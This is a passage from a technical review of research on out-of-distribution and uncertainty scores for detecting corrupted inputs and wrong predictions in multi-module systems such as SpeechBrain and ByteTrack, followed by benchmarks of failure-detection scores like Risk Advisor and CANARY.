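The researchers wanted systems with several modules, open code, good documentation, public training data and ready-trained models, which ruled out most industrial products. They chose four:

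- *Udacity* predicts a car's steering angle. Three separately trained networks each process two consecutive camera images, and the system averages their answers. It came second in a self-driving competition.
- *ByteTrack* follows objects through a video. A detector, the neural network YOLO, draws boxes around the objects in each frame, and a tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next. The researchers tried three trackers. Two of them, Track and SORT, are conventional software that uses only the boxes, while DeepSORT contains a neural network and also uses the images.
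- *SpeechBrain* turns speech into text. An encoder converts the sound into features, and a decoder converts the features into words.
- *ConvLab-2* holds a conversation to complete a task, such as booking a hotel. One module interprets the user's sentence, another keeps a record of what the user wants, a third decides how to respond and a fourth puts the response into words.

Each system has its own performance measure. For Udacity it is the root mean square error of the steering angle, and for ConvLab-2 it is the share of dialogues that complete the task. ByteTrack's accuracy is one minus the ratio of errors (missed objects, false detections and mistaken links) to objects present. SpeechBrain's word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Extra words can push this rate above 100%. If someone says three words and the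 system writes nine, at least six are extra, so the rate is at least 200%.

SpeechBrain ran in four versions, the study's configurations 1 to 4. Two of them transcribed English recordings with a CRDNN encoder and either a recurrent network (RNN) or a Transformer as decoder. The other two transcribed Italian recordings with an RNN decoder and either a CRDNN or wav2vec 2.0 as encoder. The names used here are English-RNN, English-Transformer, Italian-CRDNN and Italian-wav2vec.

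### Fifteen corrupted copies of each dataset

To imitate difficult conditions, Wang and colleagues applied five corruptions to each type of data, at three levels of severity. They added random noise, motion blur or artificial snow to images, lowered the contrast or made the pixels coarser. They added echo, distortion or background noise to recordings, or changed the speed or pitch. In text, they wrote digits as words, deleted characters, replaced characters, swapped pairs of characters or added common misspellings.

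This design needs no new labels, because a noisy recording contains the same words as the clean one. Each corrupted input also has a clean version, so any difference in score or error between the two comes from the corruption, apart from the randomness of dropout. But the shifts are artificial, and a new accent or an unfamiliar road layout may affect a network quite differently from static added to every file. The three levels also do not always change the input in the same direction. The lowest level of the speed corruption slows a recording to 0.8 times its normal speed, while the other two speed it up to 1.5 and 2 times.

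At the highest severity, the corruptions raised Udacity's steering error by 178% on average. Strong motion blur raised it from 0.045 to 0.143. The most robust of the system's three networks had an error of only 0.104 under the same blur, so averaging the three predictions made the system less accurate than its best network. A score that identified the other two networks' bad predictions would have been valuable, but the study reports only Udacity's accuracy, with no OOD or uncertainty results.

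Even the mildest corruptions cut ConvLab-2's successes by about a fifth on average. Heavy character swapping cut its best version's success rate from 70.5% to 3.2%. ByteTrack's accuracy fell by about 41% on average at the highest severity, according to the paper's table. The paper's text gives the average as 59.5%, but that is the table's figure for one corruption with one tracker.

In speech recognition, good results on clean recordings did not ensure good results on noisy ones. English-Transformer had a word error rate of 3.5% on clean speech and 89.6% in strong background noise, while English-RNN's rate rose only from 21.2% to 24.3% in the same noise. Even mild echo raised English-Transformer's rate from 3.5% to 10.0%, although the researchers listened to mildly corrupted recordings and found no effect on human perception. Oddly, a small change of pitch lowered English-RNN's error rate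 from 21.2% to 11.4%.

### How the study calculated the scores

The researchers used Mahalanobis distance and kernel density as OOD scores, both measured in the next-to-last layer of each network. For the uncertainty scores, they left dropout on at a rate of 0.1 and ran each input ten times. They calculated VR, which compares the runs with one another, and VRO, which compares them with the network's ordinary prediction.

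The measure of similarity depends on the type of output. For boxes, Wang and colleagues divide the area two boxes share by the total area they cover. For tracks they use ByteTrack's accuracy measure, and for sentences BLEU, a measure of shared phrases that originated in machine translation. The paper lists all three as distances, although higher values mean greater similarity. If any two of three dropout runs draw boxes with a similarity of 0.9, but each box has a similarity of only 0.5 to the ordinary box, VR is 0.1 and VRO is 0.5, because the runs agree less closely with the system's actual output than with one another.

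### Detecting the corruption

The researchers compared each input's score with the score of the same input at the next lower severity, starting from the clean version. They report an effect size, the probability that the more corrupted version has the higher score. An effect size of 1.00 means the score practically always rises with corruption, and 0.5 means it is as likely to rise as to fall, ignoring ties.

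In SpeechBrain, Mahalanobis distance detected corruption much better in the encoder than in the decoder. In the three versions with a CRDNN encoder, the effect size for mild corruption was 1.00 in the encoder for all five types of corruption. In the decoder it was 0.67 to 0.73 for English-RNN, 0.46 to 0.51 for English-Transformer and 0.36 to 0.53 for Italian-CRDNN. Wang and colleagues conclude that OOD scores generally work better on the first module in a chain than on later ones, and suggest this is because the first module receives the corrupted input directly.

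The tables support this less uniformly than the conclusion implies. With kernel density, the decoder's effect size for mild corruption was 1.00 for all five corruptions in all four versions of SpeechBrain, while the encoder's ranged from 0.49 to 1.00. ByteTrack also has exceptions. Kernel density detected corruption well in the detector and not at all in DeepSORT, as the conclusion predicts, but Mahalanobis distance had a larger effect size for mild motion blur in DeepSORT (0.67) than in the detector (0.30). Which module detected a shift better therefore depended on the score as well as on the order of the modules.

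The inputs with the highest scores also differed between modules. The researchers listed the 1% of recordings with the highest OOD scores in SpeechBrain's encoder, did the same for the decoder, and counted the recordings on both lists. For the English data, each list had 26 recordings, and at most three were on both. Lists this short are weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings would share only about a quarter of a recording on average.

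The overlap in the top 10% is more informative, since unrelated rankings would share 10% of those entries. This overlap ranged from 0.3% to 36.0% in SpeechBrain and from 1.5% to 45.7% in ByteTrack with DeepSORT. Across all recordings, the rank correlation between encoder and decoder scores ranged from −0.47 to 0.57. The lowest values came from kernel density in the two Italian versions, where recordings with high encoder scores often had low decoder scores. An engineer monitoring the encoder would therefore review quite different recordings from one monitoring the decoder.

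### Do the scores track the system's errors?

To test whether scores that detect corruption also track mistakes, Wang and colleagues used SpeechBrain as their example and measured how changes in each module's score correlate with changes in the system's word error rate. They used *Kendall's tau*, a rank correlation that compares cases in pairs. Suppose background noise raises the score of recording A more than that of recording B. The pair is concordant if the noise also raises A's error rate more, and discordant if it raises B's more. Without ties,

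τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

A tau of 0.4 means the score orders 70% of pairs correctly and 30% incorrectly. The table gives the lowest and highest tau over the 15 combinations of corruption and severity.

| Version | VRO, encoder | VRO, decoder | Kernel density, encoder | Kernel density, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-RNN | −0.09 to 0.13 | 0.27 to 0.63 | −0.03 to 0.07 | −0.04 to 0.09 |
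| English-Transformer | −0.01 to 0.34 | 0.01 to 0.81 | 0.02 to 0.38 | 0.12 to 0.81 |
| Italian-CRDNN | 0.03 to 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.49 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.05 to 0.43 |
| Italian-wav2vec | 0.05 to 0.46 | 0.21 to 0.61 | −0.02 to 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.53 |

The decoder's uncertainty tracked errors better than the encoder's in all 60 tests. Its average tau was between 0.30 and 0.42 in each version, which makes it a useful but far from reliable measure. Kernel density showed a similar advantage for the decoder in three of the four versions.

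The exception is English-RNN. Its decoder's kernel density score separated clean recordings from corrupted ones almost perfectly, with an effect size of 1.00 for every mild corruption, but the score's correlation with the change in error was never above 0.09. This is the study's clearest example of a score that detects a shift but is almost useless for identifying which outputs the shift has made worse.

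The decoder's advantage probably comes partly from its place in the system. Its output is the transcript itself, so when its dropout runs produce different sentences, they differ in the words used to calculate the error rate. The encoder produces only a list of features, which is neither right nor wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty scores may not be very meaningful for modules that make no prediction of their own.

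The encoder and decoder may also not be separate modules in the way that a detector and a tracker are. SpeechBrain's *CRDNN with CTC/Attention and RNNLM trained on LibriSpeech*, which describes a published English recogniser, treats the CRDNN and its decoders as a single block, the acoustic model. If English-RNN has the same structure, the experiment compares an early and a late part of one model. The results may then reflect distance from the output more than how errors spread between independent components.

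A correlation between the two modules' uncertainty can't show that errors spread from one to the other. In Italian-wav2vec, changes in the encoder's and the decoder's VRO were clearly correlated, with a tau of 0.32 to 0.71, while in English-RNN tau ranged only from −0.09 to 0.14. This fits the finding that the encoder's uncertainty was more informative about errors in Italian-wav2vec. But a noisy recording could also disturb both modules separately, without an error passing between them. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to change the encoder's output while keeping the recording the same, which the study didn't do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the first module's output on the second remains unclear.

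The way modules are connected may affect whether their uncertainties are correlated. With ByteTrack, which uses only the detector's boxes, changes in the two modules' uncertainty were weakly to moderately correlated. With DeepSORT, which also uses the images, the correlation was mostly close to zero, which the researchers attribute to the more complicated flow of data. ConvLab-2 is more complicated still, because each module runs several times per dialogue and some keep a record of earlier turns. The researchers found no correlation between its modules' uncertainty scores, and the scores worked only in the module that interprets the user's sentences.

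The correlations with error are available only for SpeechBrain. They also compare changes in the score with changes in error, which requires a clean version of each recording. In use, the system has only the noisy recording and one score, and that score also reflects everything else about the recording, such as an uncommon topic or a fast speaker. A good correlation between changes therefore doesn't guarantee that the raw scores would rank a day's recordings well.

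The scores also did not always improve as conditions worsened. When the researchers increased the speed from 1.5 to 2 times, English-RNN's word error rate rose from 61% to 116%, but the tau of the decoder's VRO fell from 0.62 to 0.27. The same happened in both Italian versions, but in English-Transformer tau rose from 0.53 to 0.81.

### Failures that some scores missed

Several scores stayed low or fell while a system was failing. For example, when the researchers went from a moderate to a strong reduction in contrast, the accuracy of the ByteTrack version with the conventional tracker Track fell from 0.726 to 0.283. The tracker's uncertainty, measured by VR, usually fell instead of rising, with an effect size of 0.10. With DeepSORT as the tracker, the effect size was 0.01.

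Wang and colleagues found that the tracker often returned nothing. If a person is barely visible and all ten dropout runs miss them, the ten empty results count as complete agreement, and VR is 0, its lowest possible value. If the ordinary run still tracks the person, each dropout run differs from it completely and VRO is 1. VRO did rise in the experiment, though with a modest effect size of 0.63. Comparing with the ordinary prediction reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because VRO would also be 0 if the ordinary run missed the person too.

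In ConvLab-2, the misleading score was Mahalanobis distance. As more characters were deleted from the user's sentences, the distance in the module that interprets them tended to rise from clean to mild corruption (effect size 0.98) and from mild to moderate (0.80). From moderate to severe, it tended to fall (0.16), although the success rate of the best version dropped from 31.5% to 13.7%. Anyone who relied on the distance would have judged the most badly damaged sentences to be more normal than the moderately damaged ones. The same reversal, which the researchers don't explain, occurred with replaced characters, swapped characters and misspellings, and in both of the language models tried in that module, BERT and MILU.

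Mahalanobis distance also failed for English-Transformer when the recordings went from slightly slow to 1.5 times normal speed. The word error rate rose from 4.7% to 33.9%, while the distance in the encoder fell in most cases, with an effect size of 0.19. Slow and fast speech are both unfamiliar, and the encoder's features may have moved further for the slow speech, even though the system could still transcribe it.

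In all three cases, at least one other score rose. Both OOD scores in ByteTrack's detector responded strongly to the loss of contrast, with effect sizes of 1.00 and 0.97. Kernel density and VR both rose when characters disappeared, and VR rose when the speech accelerated. This is a good reason to monitor more than one score, but when the scores conflict, the engineer must decide which to believe before anyone knows whether the output is right.

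A failure that was harder to detect occurred when the researchers wrote digits as words, such as "seven" for "7". The success rate fell from 70.5% to 55.6% at the highest severity. In the BERT version of the interpreting module, the effect sizes for Mahalanobis distance were close to 0.5 at each step, and VR rose in only 6% to 12% of comparisons. VR probably stayed the same for most sentences, since many contain no digits. But one misread date or time can make a booking fail, and averaging a score over a dialogue could easily hide that error.

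### Rejecting the worst-scored 1%

The study's abstract reports that combining OOD and uncertainty scores improved performance on corrupted data by up to 38%. This figure comes from an experiment with rejection in SpeechBrain. Wang and colleagues withheld the transcripts with the worst scores and measured how far the word error rate fell on the rest. They used VRO and kernel density, both from the decoder, and compared five strategies for choosing n transcripts to reject:

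1. *Uncertainty only*: reject the n most uncertain.
2. *Distance only*: reject the n with the highest OOD scores.
3. *Uncertainty, then distance*: reject the n/2 most uncertain, then the n/2 of the remainder with the highest OOD scores.
4. *Distance, then uncertainty*: the same in the opposite order.
5. *Both rankings together*: rank all transcripts by each score and reject the top n that the two rankings have in common.

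They conclude that the three strategies for combining the scores usually do better than either score alone. The results for 1% rejection support this only for the strategy that uses both rankings together, which beat both single scores in 57 of the 60 combinations of version, corruption and severity. "Uncertainty, then distance" beat both in 6, and "distance, then uncertainty" in 8.

It is also not entirely clear how many transcripts the winning strategy removed. Its title refers to rejecting "either" uncertain or OOD outputs, but its description refers to outputs "common" to the two rankings. If it rejected the top 1% of *each* ranking, it withheld up to twice as many transcripts as the strategies it beat. Some results fit that reading. For Italian-CRDNN with mild background noise, uncertainty alone reduced the error rate by 1.63% and distance alone by 0.69%. The combined strategy reduced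 it by 2.28%, close to their sum of 2.32%. But under stronger corruption, the combined strategy's gain was often much larger than the sum, which rejecting both lists can't explain. A count of the transcripts each strategy removed would settle the question.

The 38% figure is an extreme case. It is the 37.9% relative reduction in English-RNN's word error rate on slightly slowed recordings. Using uncertainty alone gave a 36.0% reduction on the same recordings, so the OOD score contributed at most about two percentage points. The largest reduction from any strategy was 12.3% for English-Transformer, 5.4% for Italian-wav2vec and 3.6% for Italian-CRDNN.

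The published figures suggest how rejecting only 1% of outputs could reduce the error rate by 38%. English-RNN's error rate on the slowed recordings was 21.4%, averaged over 2,600 recordings. If this is the average of each recording's error rate, the individual rates add up to 0.214 × 2,600 ≈ 556. After 26 recordings were rejected, the average over the remaining 2,574 was about 13.3%, for a total of about 342. The 26 rejected recordings therefore account for the difference of 214, which is an average of about 8 errors for every word spoken. If the error rate is instead all errors divided by all words, the result is the same, provided the rejected recordings were of average length.

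Wrong and missing words can contribute at most one error per spoken word. The other seven errors per word must be extra words, so the transcript of a five-word sentence would contain at least 35 extra words. The decoder probably failed to stop occasionally, and these few long transcripts caused much of the total error. This is an inference from the averages, since the paper doesn't show the transcripts.

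Two other facts support the same conclusion. First, SpeechBrain reports a word error rate of 3.09% for the published English recogniser with a CRDNN encoder and an RNN language model, compared with 21.2% for English-RNN on clean recordings. The study doesn't identify the exact model it used, so the two may differ in other respects. Second, mild corruption seemed to improve the system. If a handful of runaway transcripts dominated the average, a slight change of pitch could lower the error rate by preventing some of them.

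Detecting runaway transcripts is worthwhile, but it may not require an uncertainty score. Comparing the transcript's length with the recording's would probably catch many of them. The experiment didn't test this simple check, so it can't show how much the scores add to it.

The OOD score did little for English-RNN. Rejecting the 1% of transcripts with the highest kernel density scores slightly increased its error rate in 9 of the 15 tests, as one might expect from a score with almost no correlation to error. For English-Transformer, however, the OOD score alone did at least as well as uncertainty alone in every test. An engineer would need labelled recordings from the system in question to know which score to use.

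All the strategies achieved less as corruption became more severe, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that better scores are necessary. Another reason is that rejecting 1% of transcripts can't help much when nearly all of them are wrong. With strong echo, English-Transformer's word error rate was 85.2%. If no transcript has more errors than words, rejecting the worst 1% could lower the rate only to (85.2 − 1) / 0.99 ≈ 85.05%, a relative reduction of 0.18%. The combined strategy achieved 0.17%, so its scores may have worked almost perfectly.

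The study also reports no results for rejecting transcripts at random. Random rejection has an expected gain of zero, but when a few transcripts account for much of the error, the result of any one draw depends heavily on whether it includes them. Without repeated random draws, it's hard to tell how many of the gains of one or two per cent are larger than chance would produce. The researchers also chose VRO, kernel density and the decoder using earlier results from the same recordings, which tends to make the gains look larger than they would be on new data.

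### Later work on systems of several modules

A brief search found no replication of the study on these four systems or any others. Some of the researchers later moved on to uncertainty in language models. Other work since 2022 has examined how the parts of an AI system affect one another, but with different aims and methods.

One reason scores from single modules can mislead is that engineers usually calibrate each module on data like its own training data. Once they connect the modules, the second receives the first's imperfect output instead of the clean inputs it learned from. *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules* (2023) points out that assembling the system is therefore enough to create a distribution shift, even if nothing outside has changed, and proposes calibrating the system as a whole. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in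 the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) goes further and argues that an uncertainty score has meaning only in relation to the consequences for whatever part of the system acts on it. The same uncertainty about an object's position might matter a great deal for planning an overtaking manoeuvre and very little for counting traffic.

The closest later work to Wang's experiments is by Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*. They also corrupt the inputs of a system with several neural networks, which inspects railways. They check each module against consistency rules instead of calculating OOD or uncertainty scores. For example, adding artificial fog to an image may cause a detector to lose some objects, but should not make it report new ones. They then calculate each module's *failure contribution*, the share of failed tests in which that module broke its rules. If 100 tests fail and the detector broke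 a rule in 80 of them, its failure contribution is 0.8.

This helps engineers find the weak module without labelled data. The average over many tests is more informative than blaming the first module to break a rule, because an earlier module may have passed on an error that its own rules didn't cover. But a test counts as failed when any module breaks a rule, whether or not the system's final answer is wrong. A detector that misses the same crack in the clean and the foggy image passes because its outputs are consistent.

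Other researchers model the spread of errors directly. *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines* (Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator that estimates how errors accumulate when software developers connect several AI security tools, and applies it to two case studies. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) describes each connection between two modules of a self-driving vehicle with two numbers, one for how strongly an error in the earlier module raises the later module's error rate and one for how quickly that effect fades as new sensor data arrive. These numbers describe how one module's errors affect another's, which correlations between the modules' scores cannot establish.

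There is still no general theory of how uncertainty passes through a system of models. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN* (2025), which studies a series of neural networks that reconstructs particle paths in physics experiments, notes that its authors know of no theoretical analysis of this for chains of deep-learning models. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* that researchers working on systems built around large language models still often study uncertainty one output at a time.

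## Benchmarks that test whether scores flag single wrong predictions

In the speech-recognition experiments by Wang and colleagues, one distance score separated clean recordings from corrupted ones almost perfectly but was nearly useless for finding bad transcripts. Benchmarks on single models can test the same problem on a larger scale, because researchers know the right answer to every input and can check whether the score flags the wrong predictions.

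### One score, two tests

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two jobs for a monitor, a component that rejects some of a model's outputs during use. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the ideal monitor rejects every input that does not come from the training distribution. In failure detection, which the paper calls *out-of-model-scope detection*, it rejects every input the model gets wrong. Engineers build monitors for both jobs in the same way, from the training data and usually the network's own features, but test them differently. Replacing the network changes the ideal failure monitor but not the ideal OOD monitor, which depends only on the data.

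An example from their paper lets us calculate how much the two jobs differ. A network classifies CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 93.7% accuracy. Its accuracy falls to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the researchers brighten the photographs. Suppose half the inputs are originals and half are brightened, and a perfect OOD detector rejects exactly the brightened half. In the last row, photographs of objects outside the ten classes replace the brightened ones.

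| Unusual half of the inputs | Model's accuracy on that half | Share of rejections that are errors | Share of all errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness factor 2 | 80.4% | 19.6% | 76% |
| Brightness factor 3 | 55.2% | 44.8% | 88% |
| Brightness factor 4 | 37.9% | 62.1% | 91% |
| New classes | 0% | 100% | 94% |

At factor 2, a detector with a perfect AUROC for OOD detection would discard four correct answers for every error it caught and would miss about a quarter of the errors.

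Someone also has to decide which of these photographs count as out-of-distribution (OOD), and Guérin and colleagues see no objective way to do so. One option is to call a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. But that definition applies only to whole sets, so a monitor can't use it to decide whether to reject a single image.

Their experiments covered 27 OOD test sets, two network designs and six monitors. The test sets included new classes, changes such as blur and brightness, and adversarial attacks, which are tiny alterations designed to make a network fail. The researchers conclude that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors on OOD detection does not identify the one that best catches errors. They also found that monitors improve when fitted only to training examples the model classifies correctly.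 *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which also judges monitors by wrong predictions, points out that training data often contain misclassified examples. A monitor fitted to all the training data treats some of the model's mistakes as normal.

The same score can also do well on one test and badly on the other. Lahoti and colleagues trained income classifiers on census records of men and tested them on men and women. The confidence of one classifier, a support vector machine, had an AUROC of 0.85 for finding wrong predictions but only 0.42 for distinguishing women, the unfamiliar group, from men. A value below 0.5 means that the model tended to be more confident about women, which is a fault in an OOD detector but matters in a failure detector only if the model was wrong more often about women.

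Researchers working on camera-guided aircraft landing also use the distinction, though not always with the same meaning. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) follows Guérin's definition and describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) also uses the term "out-of-model-scope", but for inputs whose internal representation lacks the features that the network's output stage relies on. The network could still predict correctly on such inputs, so this definition describes another warning sign of errors rather than the errors themselves.

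### Classes the model was never taught

OOD detection is much easier to defend when the unusual inputs belong to classes that were absent from training. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs can't classify a frog correctly, and it can't output "neither" because its probabilities for cat and dog must add up to one. Guérin and colleagues accept this. On new classes, the classifier makes no correct predictions for an OOD detector to discard, as the last row of the table shows. Even a perfect detector would still leave the classifier's errors on familiar inputs.

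*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing scores can't reliably detect inputs from a different distribution. Such an input may have ordinary features, and the model may be confident about which of its known labels to assign. For example, a network trained to separate cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes a dog from both. If the dog shares the features the network uses to recognise trucks, the network may label it "truck" with high confidence.

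They show this with a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Failing to flag the dogs is also a failure by Guérin's standard, because the network has no correct label for a dog.

Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem comes from the features and how much from the way of measuring distance. They used four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network and each set of unfamiliar images, they trained a simple classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector could not be trained this way because it has not seen the unfamiliar images. Even this "oracle" could not separate the harder sets cleanly. The researchers call the shortfall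 irreducible, which is slightly too strong because the oracle draws only a flat boundary between the two groups, and a more flexible classifier might separate them better.

Second, most features are irrelevant to any given kind of unfamiliar image. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose which feature directions to keep, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of images made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose the directions in advance without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

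Li and colleagues also reject the usual remedies, including larger models, ensembles, combinations of distance with logits, and training on examples of unfamiliar images. They grant that the methods sometimes achieve reasonable results on benchmarks. Their argument rules out a general guarantee, but how often a score misses a new class in a particular application still has to be tested. They also argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes may lack the information a detector needs. If so, engineers would need to change their detectors, not just grade them on errors as Guérin proposes.

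### Risk Advisor: separating the causes of error

Guérin and colleagues note that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed softmax confidence as a baseline in 2017 and evaluated it on both wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs, but as two separate problems. Lahoti and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, *Can you trust your model's uncertainty?*, to support the objection that calibrated confidence doesn't account for distribution shift.

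Their own answer is a system called Risk Advisor, which aims to predict errors and also to identify their causes. It works with any finished classifier:

1. Run the classifier on its training data and mark each prediction as right or wrong.
2. Train ten models, each made of many small decision trees, to predict from the input whether the classifier will be wrong.
3. For a new input, average the ten predicted probabilities of error.
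4. Split the uncertainty of that average into an aleatoric and an epistemic part with the entropy recipe described earlier.

The researchers associate each number with one cause of failure. A high predicted probability of error should indicate a classifier too simple for its task, which tends to fail repeatedly in the same places. A high aleatoric part should indicate noise, and a high epistemic part should indicate distribution shift. The *risk score* is the sum of all three.

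The sum has a property that the paper doesn't discuss. The aleatoric and epistemic parts add up to the entropy of the average probability, so the risk score depends only on that average, p:

risk score = p + H(p).

The score is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 whether all ten models predict a 50% chance of error or five predict 0% and five predict 100%. If all ten predict 100%, it falls to 1 + 0 = 1. The score peaks when p, the average predicted chance of error, is two thirds, and below that level it ranks inputs exactly as p alone would. Separating noise from shift can help engineers choose a remedy, but it adds nothing to the ranking unless they weight the two parts differently, which Lahoti and colleagues mention but did not do in their experiments.

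The risk score detected wrong predictions well. Its AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 across 27 combinations of dataset and classifier, and in 26 of them it matched or exceeded the AUROC of the classifier's own confidence. One of the largest gains, 18 points, was for a neural network trained to predict the quality of white wine and tested on both white and red, where the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.75.

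The evidence that the system identifies causes is much thinner. It comes mainly from three artificial datasets with two input features each, so that the researchers could draw maps of the results:

- For model limits, they fitted a straight boundary to two classes arranged in concentric circles. The predicted probability of error was high where the classifier failed.
- For shift, they trained a network on one cluster of points and added a second cluster at test time. The epistemic part was high around the new cluster, despite some noise.
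- For noise, they blurred two crescent-shaped classes into each other. The aleatoric part was high where the classes overlapped.

Lahoti and colleagues judged these results by looking at the maps and report no numbers for them. Each test also has one main cause of error and shows only the component that should respond to that cause. The maps therefore don't show whether the other two components stay low, which an engineer would need to know to choose between collecting data and replacing the model.

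On real data, the researchers could test only the shift component, because nobody knows which real errors come from noise and which from model limits. They measured how well the epistemic part separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, such as white wine from red, but not how well it found errors caused by the shift. Its AUROC for this separation ranged from 0.48 to 0.91. The paper's text says it was always above 0.5, but the table gives 0.48 for the support vector machine on the census data.

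A more practical test supports the epistemic part better. The researchers trained a heart-disease classifier on American patients and tested it on patients from other countries as well. They then used the epistemic part to choose which extra examples to add to the training data. Adding 20% of the available examples raised accuracy on patients from other countries from about 0.6 to 0.9. When the researchers chose examples by the classifier's confidence, by the Trust Score or at random, accuracy stayed near 0.7 even with 40%.

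### CANARY: adding distance to softmax confidence

If distance and confidence contain different information, combining them should find more errors than either alone. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested this on image classifiers and found that softmax confidence already contains most of the information in distance scores.

Shin and Kim start from a weakness in confidence. Because it is a single number computed from hundreds of features, many small changes to the features at any given input leave it practically the same. In ViT-B/16, an image classifier with 768 features in its next-to-last layer, this is true of changes along 767 of the 768 independent directions. A distance score can respond to such changes. But measuring distance within the predicted class instead of across all the training data raised the AUROC for finding errors by 5.6 points when they used distance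 alone, and by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence. Most of the advantage had come from how well an input fits its class, which confidence already reflects.

Their method, CANARY, therefore removes the directions in which the features vary most, because these mainly distinguish the classes, and measures distance in what is left:

1. Take the features of all training images that the classifier gets right, and remove the 512 directions of greatest variation.
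2. Do the same for the new image, and measure its distance to the hundredth-nearest training image of the class the model predicts.
3. Convert the distance into s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images that are farther from their neighbours than the new image is. Convert confidence into s_m, the share of those images on which the model was no more confident.
4. Combine the two as S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r. A low S is a warning.

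The weight w is chosen using ordinary validation images, without any shifted data. It ranged from 0.70 for the network with the least reliable confidence to 0.95 for those with the most reliable. Suppose an image has an s_m of 0.60 but an s_r of only 0.05, meaning it is farther from its neighbours than 95% of the correct ones. An image at a typical distance (s_r = 0.5) would get the same S with an s_m of 0.53 if w = 0.95, or 0.22 if w = 0.70.

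Shin and Kim compared CANARY with 19 other scores on ImageNet. They used 15 artificial corruptions, each at five levels of severity, and two collections with natural shifts. ImageNet-A contains photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The table gives the AUROC for finding wrong predictions, averaged over these 77 conditions.

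| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| Trust Score | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

Distance alone detected errors less well than confidence in every network, and its performance varied widely. Mahalanobis distance was a fair error detector in ConvNeXt-B but worse than chance in ViT-B/16, where wrong predictions tended to lie closer to the training data than correct ones. Shin and Kim follow an evaluation protocol from *A call to reflect on evaluation practices for failure detection in image classification* (2023), by Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues. They cite it as confirming that none of the alternative scores calculated from the logits consistently outperforms softmax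 confidence.

The gain from CANARY is small. Among 10,000 pairs of a wrong and a right prediction, it puts about 88 more in the correct order than confidence does for EfficientNet-B4, and about 8 more for ViT-B/16. Its main advantage is that it rarely ranks predictions worse than confidence does. Across five networks, each tested under 77 conditions, it matched or beat confidence by AUROC in 379 of 385 cases, and the largest loss was 0.0002. It matched or beat confidence in 382 cases by the researchers' preferred measure, which compares the risk–coverage curve with the best curve possible for a model with the same error rate. However, these cases are far from independent, because the networks all classified the same images and 375 of the 385 cases are artificial corruptions.

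The method helped more on natural shifts than on artificial ones, and more where confidence was already a poor guide to errors. Shin and Kim tested two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in the last stage of training. In the version whose confidence was a poorer guide to errors, CANARY raised the AUROC by 0.42 points across the shifts and by 1.04 points on ObjectNet, another dataset with natural shifts. In the other version, the gains were 0.08 points across the shifts and practically zero on ObjectNet. The researchers take this as proof that the quality of the confidence score determines the gain. But changing the last stage of training also changes the features CANARY uses to measure distance, and the comparison covers only one pair of networks. They acknowledge that they observed the pattern in nine networks and did not derive it mathematically.

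Where confidence was already good, CANARY added little or nothing. On ViT-L/16, a larger model of the same family, it did slightly worse than confidence in 11 of 77 conditions. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, it improved the average for both networks tested, but another distance-based score did better. CANARY also can't detect an input that looks like a typical member of the wrong class and produces no signal in the remaining directions. A dog with the features of a cat, as in Li's experiment, might be one example.

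### Two regression models with reference answers

Two studies from 2026 compared the uncertainty of regression models, which predict quantities instead of classes, with errors measured against a reference answer. Both found that uncertainty became less reliable on unusual inputs.

*OmniPilot* (Balamurugan and Bush, 2026) advises users of a shared computing cluster on how to run large language models. Among other quantities, it predicts how many tokens (pieces of text) per second a model will process on given hardware. It puts conformal intervals around its predictions that should contain the true value 80% of the time. On configurations like those in its 460 benchmark runs, the average error was 6.2%.

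The researchers then made predictions for five configurations outside that range and measured the actual speeds. One used a model from an unfamiliar family, and the others used a familiar model with longer texts or more simultaneous requests than before. The errors were between 24% and 46%, and none of the five intervals contained the measured speed. For the unfamiliar model, the system predicted 17,026 tokens per second, with an interval from 14,560 to 20,327, and the measured speed was 11,633. Five misses would occur about three times in 10,000 if coverage were 80% and the cases were independent, but four of the five cases involve the same model, so they are not independent.

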